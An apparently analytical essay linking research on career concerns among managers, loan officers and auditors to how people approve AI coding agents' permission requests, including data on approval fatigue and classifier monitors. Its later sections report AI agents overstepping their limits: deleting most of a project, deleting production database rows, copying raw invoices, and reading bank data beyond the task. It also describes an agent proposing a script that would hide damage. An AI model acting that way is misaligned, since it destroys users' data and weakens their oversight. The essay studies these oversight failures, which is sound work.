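Most people who review an AI agent's actions answer to a boss, as company managers, financial analysts, loan officers and auditors do, rather than making their decisions in public like bail judges and tennis umpires. Of these four jobs, the loan officer's is most like reviewing an agent's actions, because loan officers decide on other people's requests and their bad approvals, unlike their wrongful refusals, usually leave a record.

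### Managers protected from takeover

If fear for their jobs makes people timid, they should take more risks when their jobs are safer. Changes in American company law made it possible to test this. In the 1980s, many managers feared a hostile takeover, in which an outside buyer acquires a company against its managers' wishes and often replaces them. Between 1985 and 1991, 30 states passed "business combination" laws, which barred such a buyer for three to five years from merging with the company or selling its assets unless the board had agreed beforehand. Because buyers often financed takeovers by selling assets, the laws gave managers something close to a veto.

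Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003), in *Enjoying the Quiet Life?*, relied on the fact that these laws apply to companies incorporated in a state, wherever their factories are. For example, two factories in New York might belong to companies incorporated in Delaware and California. When Delaware passed its law in 1988, only the Delaware company's managers gained protection, though both factories faced the same local economy. The researchers used about 224,000 yearly factory records from 1976 to 1995.

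Protected managers opened and closed fewer factories. In a typical year, companies shut or sold about 9% of their factories, and 6–7% were newly built or bought. Both rates fell by roughly two percentage points under the laws, so companies stayed about the same size. Wages rose by about 1% for production workers and 4% for office staff. Productivity and the return on capital fell.

Bertrand and Mullainathan conclude that many managers want a quiet life and so avoid both closing and opening factories. Closing one means layoffs and arguments with unions, and opening one takes a lot of work. They acknowledge that career concerns could have a similar effect, since a manager who starts no projects reveals little about their ability.

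Gormley and Matsa (2016), in *Playing It Safe?*, studied the same kind of law and found that protected managers made their companies less risky at the shareholders' expense, partly by buying businesses in other industries. Share prices tended to fall when companies announced these purchases, which were concentrated where managers had the most to gain from lower risk. Bertrand and Mullainathan also found that managers became more cautious, but they found no such diversification among their manufacturers. Gormley and Matsa also found that large ownership stakes made the problem worse, because a manager with most of their wealth in one company has more reason to protect it. A reviewer with a large personal stake in an agent's work might become too cautious for the same reason.

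Protection from takeovers made these managers more cautious because caution had made a takeover more likely. Buyers look for companies worth less than they could be, such as those whose managers avoid every worthwhile risk. For Leaver's utility regulators, the risky choice was to confront a company, and regulators with longer terms held more price reviews. Job security can therefore increase or reduce risk-taking, depending on what people are fired for. A reviewer whose boss fires people after outages would probably block fewer agent actions if the job were secure, while one whose boss fires people for delaying the product team might block more.

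Whether a reviewer who wants a quiet life approves or blocks an action also depends on the software. If unanswered requests expire, the reviewer will block by default, but if a prompt stays on the screen until someone answers it, the same reviewer will probably approve. Managers who open or close a factory spend months on a project they started themselves, so the size of these effects is a poor guide to how someone who answers requests in seconds will behave.

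### Young fund managers and analysts

In Holmstrom's model, career pressure is strongest for newcomers. Chevalier and Ellison (1999) found this pattern in *Career Concerns of Mutual Fund Managers*. Poor performance increased the risk of job loss more for younger managers than for older ones. Younger managers also took less risk through their choice of shares and held more conventional portfolios.

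A conventional portfolio could simply be a sensible choice for someone with little experience. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000) came closer to separating the two explanations in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*. Analysts predict companies' profits, so researchers can measure both a forecast's error and its distance from other analysts' forecasts. Inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts and, with accuracy held constant, over bold ones. Consistent with these incentives, they stayed closer to the consensus and were slower to publish.

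This fits Avery and Chevalier's prediction that people herd early in their careers better than it fits Prendergast and Stole's prediction that they act impetuously. But experienced analysts may also depart from the consensus because they have better information, whatever their career incentives. The penalty for bold forecasts is therefore stronger evidence of career concerns than the difference in behaviour between experienced and inexperienced analysts.

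For a reviewer, the closest equivalent to the analysts' consensus may be the team's usual approval rate. A newcomer who sees colleagues approve 98% of requests has a reason to approve a doubtful one, while a newcomer whose team often blocks requests has a reason to block it. But everyone eventually learns a company's profits, so an analyst who was right to depart from the consensus can prove it, whereas a reviewer who was right to block an action often can't.

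### Loan officers who leave credit limits alone

In the early 2000s, government-owned banks held 83% of deposits in India. Their loan officers reviewed each business borrower's credit limit every year, using a formula based mainly on the firm's expected sales or its assets. In *Banking Reform in India* (2004), Banerjee, Cole and Duflo examined the files of 253 firms at one of the better-run banks.

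In 64% of reviews, the new limit was exactly the same as the old one. Prices were rising by at least 5% a year, so an unchanged limit was worth less. Sales had grown in 73% of these cases, which suggests the firms needed more credit. Officers also lent less than the bank's rules allowed in 78% of cases.

The loan officers also often lent less than their own calculations supported. *What do banks (not) do?* (Banerjee and Duflo 2004), a short essay based on the same research, reports that 60% of the limits with a calculation on file were lower than the amount the officer had calculated. This resembles reflexive blocking, though the officers had calculated how much a firm needed, not how likely it was to repay.

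Banerjee and colleagues found that the old limit carried at least as much weight for firms that had been with the bank for less than five years as for longer-standing clients. If officers had trusted the old limit because it summed up years of experience with a client, it should have carried more weight for the longer-standing ones.

A change in government rules gave some indication of what the missing loans would have earned. In 1998, loans to a group of larger firms began to count towards a lending quota, and the bank lent these firms more. Each extra 1,000 rupees of credit raised a firm's profit by an estimated 756 rupees, and the larger firms defaulted about as often as the smaller ones. The estimate is imprecise, but Banerjee and Duflo found a drop in profits of very similar size when the government reversed much of the change in 2000.

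Much of that profit went to the borrowers, however. Banerjee and colleagues calculated that the bank needed to charge about 22% interest to cover its costs and defaults, but it was charging about 16%. An extra loan could therefore benefit the economy but lose the bank money. A similar conflict arises when an agent's action would help the team that asked for it, but any damage would fall on the reviewer's department. Blocking the action may then be right for the department even if it looks wrong to the team.

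Banerjee and Duflo argue that loan officers kept their predecessors' limits because changing them was personally risky. Promotion at these banks depended only slightly on performance. An officer who cut a firm's limit could expect complaints, perhaps to their boss. An officer who raised it became the last person to act on the loan, and so the person to blame if it went bad. Under anti-corruption law, an official whose decision brought someone else a direct financial gain could even have to prove their innocence.

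Loss-making firms usually kept their old limits too, which probably led to some of the bank's bad loans. The same incentive could therefore cause too little lending to growing firms and too much to failing ones.

The closer parallel in agent oversight is a standing permission, such as a list of commands that an agent may run without asking, because a reviewer can't respond to a new request by repeating last year's answer. An administrator who inherits such a list has little to gain by changing it. If they add a command that later causes damage, they are on record as having added it, and if they remove one, colleagues complain about the extra prompts. An outdated list could then remain in use for years, including some commands that should need approval and omitting others that no longer need it.

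### Lending after a fraud investigation

Officers may have left limits unchanged only because they didn't want to do the work. Banerjee, Cole and Duflo tested whether officers were also afraid by examining what happened when their fear should have been greatest. The Central Vigilance Commission, a federal anti-corruption body, could investigate a loan officer after a single bad loan. A case could last for years, and the officer might miss a promotion even if the commission cleared them. The banks had no comparable penalty for excessive caution.

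In an early bank-level study, Banerjee and colleagues compared monthly lending at 27 public banks with the dates on which the commission charged or punished a bank's officials. Lending at the affected bank fell about 3–5% relative to lending at the other banks. The gap lasted up to 18 months and was no longer statistically detectable after two years.

Lending had also been about 3% lower in the six months before the official action. Banerjee and colleagues explain that an investigation usually starts long before anyone announces a result, so staff may already have been worried. But a struggling bank might also lend less and attract more investigators, in which case fear would explain little of the fall.

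*Default and Punishment* (Banerjee, Cole and Duflo, 2009) used better data, with quarterly lending for about 43,000 branches and the dates when banks discovered frauds. Lending normally grew by 3.5% a quarter. In the quarter after a discovery, growth at the affected branch was 3.7 percentage points lower, so lending stopped growing. After two years, the branch was lending nearly 20% less than it otherwise would have. Growth remained unusually slow for almost three years.

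The two estimates are compatible because the 3–5% applies to an entire bank after action against one of its officials, and the 20% to the branch where a fraud came to light. With more cautious margins of error, the 20% fall becomes slightly smaller and several of the quarterly drops are no longer statistically significant, although the large drop just after the discovery remains. Some of the fall may also come from the removal of a corrupt officer who had been lending too much, since lending at these branches had grown unusually fast in some earlier quarters.

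Other branches of the same bank in the same town are a better test of whether honest officers became more careful, since the fraud had happened elsewhere. Their growth fell by about 0.7 points in the next quarter, roughly one-fourth of the effect at the affected branch, and then recovered. Honest officers seem to have become more careful after a nearby scandal, but by much less than 20%.

A reviewer might react similarly after a colleague gets into trouble for an outage. But the loan officers' fear was partly legal, and investigators suspected them of dishonesty, whereas an engineer's manager would more likely suspect incompetence. Reassurance may not help much in either case. In 1999, the commission published new guidance to calm bankers' fears, but Banerjee and colleagues found that lending fell about as much after later discoveries as after earlier ones.

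### Propping up a failing borrower

Fear of punishment may also lead a loan officer to lend more to a firm that can't repay. *Default and Punishment* includes a model in which an officer is rewarded for lending and punished for defaults. The officer can report a default or hide it by making the borrower a larger loan.

Suppose a firm borrowed 100 at 20% interest, its project failed, and it now owes 120. The officer lends it 200, of which 120 repays the old loan and 80 goes into a new project. If the new project triples the 80, the firm has 240, just enough to repay the new loan with interest. If the project fails, the firm defaults on a loan twice as large as the first.

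Whether the officer prefers to hide the default depends on how the penalty grows with the size of the loan. Suppose the penalty for a default on a loan of 100 is usually 10, but has doubled this year because investigators are watching closely. It will return to normal next year, when the firm has a 60% chance of failing again. If we ignore the officer's reward for lending, the expected penalties are as follows.

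| How the penalty grows | Report the default now | Hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Same for every default | 20 | 6 |
| In proportion to the loan | 20 | 12 |
| With the square of the loan | 20 | 24 |

The officer reports the default only in the last case. A temporary crackdown makes hiding the default more attractive, because the officer gains by waiting until the crackdown ends.

Banerjee and colleagues argue that the penalties officials actually received hardly grew with the damage. Of 76 senior bank officials whose punishments the commission published, 46 had their pay cut and 21 lost their jobs. But the commission didn't publish the sums involved, so the list doesn't show whether larger losses brought heavier penalties.

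The model predicts that bad loans will fall in the year after a fraud comes to light and rise the year after that, as some of the rescued firms fail. The data loosely follow this pattern, but the fall is too small to distinguish from chance and the rise is only weakly significant. The study gives reason to suspect that officers were hiding bad loans, but doesn't establish it.

A reviewer could face the same temptation after wrongly approving an action. Suppose an administrator approved a database change that damaged some customer records, and the agent now proposes a script that fills the gaps with estimated values to keep the app running. Undoing the original change would mean an incident report naming the administrator. Approving the script would hide the damage and might spread it to other systems. An administrator whose fear of blame makes them very strict with new requests could approve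 this one out of the same fear.

### Changing how loan officers are paid

Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2011), in *Incentivizing Calculated Risk-Taking*, set the incentives of more than 200 loan officers from Indian banks, which none of the studies above could do. The officers, who typically had ten years' experience, judged real past loan applications on a computer, and the researchers already knew how the approved loans had turned out.

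Each session had six applications. Four borrowers had repaid, one had defaulted, and the original lender had turned one down, which counted as a bad loan. The officers didn't know these proportions. The researchers randomly assigned each session one of several pay schemes, including the three below. The last column shows how confident in a loan an officer would need to be to approve it if they cared only about this pay.

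| Scheme | Approved, good loan | Approved, bad loan | Declined | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low stakes | 20 rupees | 0 | 10 rupees | 50% |
| High stakes | 50 rupees | −100 rupees | 0 | 67% |
| Bonus for approving | 20 rupees | 20 rupees | 0 | None |

The high-stakes scheme also made careful checking much more valuable. With low stakes, an officer who approved all six applications would earn 80 rupees, and one who judged all six correctly would earn 100. With high stakes, the first officer would earn nothing and the second would earn 200 rupees.

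Officers checked more of each file under high stakes. When reading was free, they opened about five sections per file on average, and high stakes raised this by about 0.4. In sessions where most sections cost three rupees each, high stakes led officers to open about one more. Their choice of how much to read resembles an administrator's choice of how many queries to run before approving a deletion.

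The extra checking improved the officers' decisions. Officers with high stakes were 11 percentage points less likely to approve a loan that had defaulted, although their overall approval rate fell by less than four points from 71%. Profit per approved loan rose by $149 to $176, about 3% of a typical loan. The umpires and elected judges mostly traded one kind of mistake for another under pressure, but these officers got better at telling good loans from bad. They had time to read, and their pay depended on both kinds of mistake.

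Paying officers a bonus for approving loans raised approvals by about eight points, for good and bad loans alike. Officers still turned down roughly a fifth of applications, though each refusal cost them 20 rupees. Cole and colleagues take this as a sign that officers had career concerns or cared about their reputation for some other reason. Professional habit or reluctance to approve an obviously bad loan in front of researchers could explain it equally well.

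Age provides slightly more direct evidence, because an officer close to retirement has less career left to protect. A 60-year-old opened about 0.36 fewer sections than a 30-year-old, or around 10% fewer. Officers from private banks, where good work probably leads to promotion sooner, also checked more than those from public banks. The officers in each comparison may differ in many other ways, so neither comparison isolates career concerns. If career concerns are the cause, they made officers more diligent, as Fama expected, but there is no evidence in these comparisons that they made officers too strict or too lenient.

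The officers' opinions of applicants changed with their pay. The researchers asked them to rate each applicant's credit risk, and told them that the ratings would not affect their earnings and that session staff would never review the ratings. But officers who earned a bonus for approving loans still rated the same applicants better, by up to 0.16 standard deviations in the detailed results, though the paper's introduction gives 0.3. They may have read less carefully and missed warning signs, or persuaded themselves that the loans they wanted to approve were safe. They may also have worried about how it would look to approve a loan they had rated badly.

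This makes it harder to detect career concerns by asking reviewers privately how likely an action is to be sound. If incentives change what reviewers believe, or what they write down even in private, their estimates will match their decisions and seem to justify them. A reviewer under pressure to approve might honestly report 99% confidence that a deletion is sound, when without that pressure they would have reported 95%.

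Delaying pay weakened the incentives. Officers who had to wait three months for their high-stakes pay bought about 1.7 fewer sections per file than officers paid immediately. A reviewer whose mistake would come to light only next year may have a similarly weak reason to check. Differences between individuals mattered more than the pay schemes. An officer at the 75th percentile for effort opened 45% more sections than one at the 25th, while moving from low to high stakes raised the number by 23%.

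A third of the applications in each session were bad, so officers who looked for problems often found them. A reviewer who finds one harmful request in a thousand gets much less encouragement to keep looking. The experiment also varied pay for a single session with no boss involved, so it is better evidence about bonuses and penalties than about reputation.

### Auditors whose checks find nothing

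Auditors are closer to reviewers in this respect, because many of their extra checks end with an innocent explanation. Brazel, Jackson, Schaefer and Stewart (2016), in *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, tested how superiors judge an auditor who investigates something suspicious. Evaluators rated the auditor lower when the extra work uncovered no error in the accounts than when it did, even though what the auditor knew at the time justified the work.

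Some of that difference could be fair, because a successful check is evidence of skill if skilled auditors are better at choosing what to investigate. But the result adds little evidence when the evaluator already knows that the suspicion was reasonable. An auditor who expects to be marked down when a check finds nothing also has a reason not to start one.

Suppose an administrator spends 20 minutes investigating each agent request that looks odd, and one odd request in ten is harmful. For every harmful request they catch, they will delay nine sound ones, for a total of three hours. When the request is to delete old orders, a mistake means 99 lost hours, so the delay is well worth it. But a manager who judges each investigation by its result will count nine failures for every success.

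The model in *Managerial Career Concerns and Investments in Information* predicted too much checking instead. Whether reviewers check too much or too little may depend on whether anyone is waiting. If an administrator's queries delay a release and find nothing, the checking looks like a waste of time. The administrator can avoid that impression by approving odd requests without looking into them, and nine times out of ten nothing will go wrong.

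## How people approve AI agent actions in practice

The largest set of figures on how people judge an AI agent's actions comes from Claude Code. Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users approve commands by reflex, but if 99 in 100 commands were sound, a perfect reviewer would approve a higher share than users do. Users do reject some plans, so they are willing to say no. But they may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39% rejection rate is a poor guide to how many commands they should have refused.

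Many users also turn off approval prompts. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. The 97% approval rate therefore excludes many of the actions that the least patient users let through. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier post, put the rate at 93%. The increase could mean that users became less careful, or that the agent improved.

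### One dangerous command per session

To find out whether people read permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers knew somebody was evaluating them but not that their approvals mattered.

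In Anthropic's head-to-head comparison, people blocked 143 commands, or 13.6% of the total. A classifier, an AI model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, so using both improved very little on the classifier alone. Reviewers who know things the classifier doesn't might add more.

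Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat, as approval fatigue would predict. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start. Tiredness within the session also explains only a small part of the failure. If the blocking rate had stayed at 17% throughout, testers would have blocked about 179 commands instead of 143. Most testers would have approved the command even when fresh, perhaps from habits they brought with them.

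The setting may have encouraged this. The testers didn't own the code and had no real data to lose, and they could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment would do much damage. But knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful than usual.

Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers blocked harmless commands, so the 13.6% refusal rate for dangerous commands is hard to interpret. If the testers refused ordinary commands 3% of the time, as Claude Code's users do, they were about 4.5 times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as an ordinary one. Late in a session, they would have been less than twice as likely, which is close to rubber-stamping.

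Anthropic sells Claude Code and wants customers to let it run longer without interruption, so it benefits from a finding that approval prompts don't work. In the post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant prompts don't lead to safe behaviour, but asks for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's related claims about attacks hidden in material the agent reads.

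Anthropic's evidence also suggests that careful reviewers do better than the testers. Anthropic reported in its earlier post that the classifier missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. Some of those actions were in the sample because an employee had refused them. Anthropic also wrote that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully, and it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

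### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to share their data. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the sessions that used the classifier.

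Users chose which mode to work in. If they kept manual approval for their riskiest work, those sessions would contain more harm even if review were equally good in both modes. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. If, hypothetically, the safety system flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of classifier sessions, there would be 63 harmful sessions per 100,000 with manual approval and 72 with the classifier, which would reverse the ranking. Without the real flagging rates, the comparison doesn't show which mode is safer.

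### What practitioners say they do

*Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, October 2026) is a study of how software practitioners handle permission requests. The researchers interviewed 18 people and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

| Survey answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Checks requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
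| Reads permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skims them | 33.6% |
| Has become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Is more careful at work than on personal projects | 30.8% |
| Approves by default | 20.6% |

These answers are self-reported and probably flattering. In response to another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with the testers' results, although the testers were a different group.

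Deadlines also came up in the interviews. One practitioner described having three hours to deliver some work and said, "I'm not going to read anything." The time pressure may come from an employer, but it leaves less time for checking whether or not anyone judges the practitioner's skill at reviewing.

The 30.8% of respondents who are more careful at work come closest to describing a career concern. If that concern is the cause, it makes them check more. The survey didn't record their reasons, though, and they may be more careful because systems at work also hold other people's data and mistakes there do more harm.

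### Reports of damaged files

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub. Of these 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described attacks that researchers had demonstrated or weaknesses that hadn't yet caused harm. The team labelled 100 reports by hand, then had an AI agent label all 290 and reviewed its work.

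Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the reports, but this doesn't mean that 105 people approved something harmful. In 80, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the command would do to the files. Six reports fall into both groups, so an uninformative prompt was the only problem with user review in 25. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

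The reports show how people come to stop relying on approval prompts. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project. The reports can't show how often people approve harmful actions, because people don't file complaints about commands they stopped in time.

### Approval with little reputation at stake

These data, including the 97% and 13.6% figures, provide very little evidence about career incentives and don't show that people rubber-stamp to protect their careers. The testers had no manager who would read their approvals, and developers working on their own projects bear the consequences themselves. Near-universal approval appears even where reputation is hardly at stake, so habit and fatigue can produce it without career pressure.

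The figures don't rule that motive out either. Many Claude Code users are employees, and Anthropic doesn't separate their approvals from those of people working for themselves. Even if it did, the two groups would also differ in their tasks and in how much damage a mistake could do.

Two smaller experiments also found many wrongful approvals, even though participants' careers were not at stake and the sessions were too short to cause much fatigue. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals, but the agent has copied the raw invoices into the file it asks to send. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, so nothing in an ordinary prompt reveals the problem.

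In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The table includes only the 34 participants who had to approve every action.

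| | Unwanted share of requests | Unwanted actions blocked | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Hossain and colleagues, ordinary prompt | 50% | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 39% | 60% | 6% |

People blocked far more when bad requests were common. This may be because they pay less attention when bad requests are rare, but the tasks differ too much to be sure. In Yan's experiment, calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as going too far, but most participants allowed it and may have welcomed the help.

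Missing information clearly contributed to wrongful approvals in Hossain and colleagues' study. Volunteers who were also shown the user's original instructions, the file's history and a statement of the action's overall effect approved 24% of the harmful requests, compared with 55% among volunteers who weren't. But they also blocked 14% of the harmless requests, compared with 8%. If those rates held for 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, the effect of the fuller prompt would depend on the type of action. For deletions, where a wrongful approval loses 99 hours, it would reduce the total loss from about 627 hours to 380. For restarts, where either mistake loses an hour, it would increase the total from 88 hours to 143. A reviewer who blocks more after reading a fuller prompt may therefore increase losses even without considering their career.

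### Reviewers who sign off for others

Code review is closer to an employee's position when approving agent actions at work, because reviewers put their names to changes that other people will depend on. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public projects in 2025. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%, and formal requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. Most of the remaining reviews were comments without a decision, so the low approval rate doesn't mean that reviewers rejected most of the code.

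In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Reviewers also wrote 22% fewer comments on agents' code in the last tenth of their reviews than in the first. Yu and colleagues think this fits habituation better than justified trust, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the code would still inspect it as closely. That argument is weak, since better code gives a reviewer less to comment on. The agents received updates during 2025, and the study didn't measure how good their code was.

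The study also cannot show how a public record affects reviewers, because their decisions were public throughout. Such a record may affect them, since engineers interviewed for *Understanding the Building Blocks of Accountability in Software Engineering* (2024) named personal standards and professional reputation as their main internal reasons for feeling accountable. One engineer followed good practices so as not to disappoint a colleague during code review. But that engineer was worried about the reviewer's opinion, and a reviewer who approves an agent's code has no human author to disappoint.

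Time spent on a review is a poor measure of care. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked developers' eye movements as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but some of it was labelled as AI-written. Reviewers looked at the labelled code for longer, but their eye movements didn't indicate a more thorough review. An employee could likewise record long review times that look diligent without checking any better.

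### Refusals and excessive blocking

Some data on employees rejecting an AI's advice comes from security operations centres, where analysts investigate possible attacks on an organisation's computers. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI assistant the researchers built for a centre at a large university. The assistant investigated alerts and drafted reports, and an analyst signed the final version. Analysts kept at least some of the draft's text in 91% of 108 cases, but agreed with its verdict in only 67% and kept its recommended action in 69%. They removed 34 recommended actions and never added one.

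The researchers had no independent check on who was right, so they could not tell whether this was excessive blocking. The analysts often knew more than the assistant. For example, the assistant was uncertain about a type of network connection that is ordinary on a campus where students run their own devices, and this pattern accounted for 15 of the uncertain alerts that analysts closed as harmless. In two other cases, someone had already taken the recommended action.

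Analysts also deleted the assistant's expressions of uncertainty from 26 reports before signing them. The analysts may have feared seeming unsure of themselves, as Almog's Upwork workers did, or they may have been more certain than the assistant. Three people handled 100 of the 108 cases and chose which alerts to give the assistant, so the percentages may not hold elsewhere.

In security work, approving an action is sometimes the more cautious choice. For *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*, Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 security practitioners, who worried that relying on AI would make them miss real attacks. One analyst thought it better to lock an account by mistake than to respond late, because an administrator could unlock it the next day. Another considered automated responses too risky. A reviewer who feared blame for a missed attack would approve too many account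 locks, but a database administrator who feared blame would block too many deletions.

Elsewhere, the evidence of excessive blocking is thin. If one in 1,000 of Claude Code's requests were harmful, at least 29 of every 30 refusals would be of sound commands, but users often refuse a command in order to redirect the agent. In the practitioner survey, 23.4% of respondents said they would never let an agent delete files. Taken literally, this answer means they would refuse even a deletion they knew to be sound, which is reflexive blocking. This might do little harm, since one interviewee preferred to carry out justified deletions personally. None of these sources links refusals to anyone's career.

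### The missing experiment

To measure how career incentives affect approval, an experimenter would have to randomly vary who sees a reviewer's record and which mistakes count against the reviewer. Building on Almog's Upwork study, a client could hire freelancers with database experience to review an agent's commands and offer some of them a chance of further paid work.

Every reviewer would receive the same stream of requests. Most would be sound, and a few would be harmful, but none would run. Some of the sound requests would look odd but have an innocent explanation, because almost anyone would approve an obviously harmless command. Each harmful request would appear at a random point in the session, to separate the effect of fatigue from differences between fast and slow reviewers.

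An experiment could divide reviewers into three groups. In the first, nobody who could identify the reviewers would see their decisions. Reviewers in the second group would discuss their record with someone who had no work to offer. Those in the third would discuss it with the same person, but this time that person could rehire them. Comparing the second and third groups would separate the effect of career concerns from that of embarrassment. The experimenter would also vary what the record contained within each group.

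| Mistakes in the record | What career concerns predict |
|---|---|
| Harmful actions approved | More blocking, including of sound actions |
| Sound actions blocked | More approval, including of harmful actions |
| Both | More checking and fewer mistakes of either kind |

If fatigue were the only cause, reviewers would block fewer actions as the session went on, and the drop would be about the same whatever the record contained. To test whether reviewers overrule labels just to look independent, the experimenter could label each action safe or dangerous, make some of the labels wrong, and show the evaluator how often each reviewer disagreed. If they do, they would overrule labels of both kinds more often when the evaluator could rehire them.

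Testing how visibility affects reviewers requires both harmful and harmless actions. Suppose reviewers block 14% of harmful actions and 3% of harmless ones when nobody is watching. If being watched raises the first figure to 20% and the second stays at 3%, they have become better at spotting danger. If the second also rises to 9%, they have mostly become more willing to say no, and the extra blocks would do more harm than good unless harmful actions were common or very damaging.

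If each reviewer saw one harmful request, such an experiment would need about 600 reviewers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 14% to 20%. Showing each reviewer several harmful requests would reduce that number, but it would also make reviewers more alert than they are in practice, where such requests are rare.

A freelancer hoping for one more job has less at stake than an employee hoping for promotion. A company could run a longer experiment by randomly choosing which teams' approval records managers see, as long as reviewers on the other teams believed their records stayed private.

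## Paying and judging reviewers

Lukyanov and colleagues show that if fear of blame makes reviewers block restarts worth approving, an organisation would do better to pay them when an approved action fails than to give them a bonus when one succeeds. The payment makes up for the reputation that an adviser expects to lose by recommending a borderline project.

### Why paying after failure costs less

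Let c be the lowest confidence at which the organisation wants reviewers to approve. Let D be what a reviewer expects to lose by approving at exactly that confidence instead of blocking, after counting any personal share in the result. This borderline reviewer expects the action to fail with probability 1 − c, so a payment t after failure is worth (1 − c)t to them in advance. It cancels the expected loss when

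t = D / (1 − c).

By the same reasoning, a bonus for success would have to be D / c.

For a restart, where c is 50%, either payment would be 2 if D is 1, but the organisation doesn't make the two payments equally often. With the average signal sharpness of 0.5 used earlier, reviewers with this threshold approve half of all requests, and 62.5% of the approved actions succeed.

| | Payment | Share of all requests that trigger it | Expected cost per request |
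|---|---|---|---|
| Pay after failure | 2 | 18.75% | 0.375 |
| Pay after success | 2 | 31.25% | 0.625 |

The payment only needs to change borderline decisions. Reviewers who are 70% sure would approve anyway, and their approvals usually succeed, so much of a success bonus goes to people whose behaviour it doesn't affect. Borderline approvals fail more often, so a larger share of the money paid after failures goes to reviewers who were unsure. This argument works for almost any spread of confidence and doesn't require reviewers to dislike risk, but it assumes that base salaries are fixed. If the organisation could cut salaries to offset the extra payments, the two schemes might cost the same.

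Lukyanov and colleagues suggest that guaranteeing an adviser continued employment, or promising not to reduce their responsibilities after a failure, would protect them in the same way as cash if the adviser values it and the organisation can commit to it.

The organisation should never pay enough to remove all the excess caution. A restart at the efficient threshold is worth nothing on average, so blocking a few restarts just above it loses very little value, while a slightly smaller payment saves money on every failure. In Lukyanov and colleagues' illustration, the adviser blocks about 51.5% of projects under the best contract, compared with 55% without protection and an efficient 50%. Compared with removing all the excess caution, this contract loses about 0.0012 in value per project and saves about 0.0024 in payments, on a scale where a whole reputation is worth 1.

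### Keeping a veto confidential

Organisations can also protect reviewers by checking approved actions before they run. In an extension of the model, an internal checker detects and vetoes some of the bad projects the adviser recommends. If prospective employers hear about the veto, they learn that the adviser recommended a bad project, so a newcomer's reputation falls from 0.50 to 0.40, as it would after a public failure. If the veto is confidential, they see only that no project went ahead, which usually means the adviser chose the safe option.

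Suppose the checker catches one bad recommendation in 20. After a confidential veto, the newcomer's reputation is still about 0.498. At the efficient threshold, the adviser's expected loss D is 0.020 without a checker, 0.010 with public vetoes and 0.006 with confidential ones. Public vetoes help a little because the adviser avoids a personal share of the project's losses.

This advantage holds only while advisers still need encouragement. Under the best contract in the illustration, a confidential checker who catches about 5% of bad recommendations is enough to remove the need for any payment, and one who catches more makes the adviser too bold. A security scanner or second approver at an approval gate would probably catch far more than 5%, so hiding its vetoes could encourage careless approvals.

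The employer in the model also knows about every veto and hides it only from outsiders. But most reviewers are judged mainly by their own manager, so confidentiality would require a separate team to run the check and keep the result from the manager, who might reasonably want to know it.

### A protected reviewer's reason to check

The main objection to failure protection is that it may discourage reviewers from checking. Lukyanov and colleagues' model leaves out hidden effort and assumes that an adviser's skill alone determines how good their information is. A real reviewer can choose whether to open the archive before approving the deletion of old orders, and protection makes skipping that step less risky for the reviewer.

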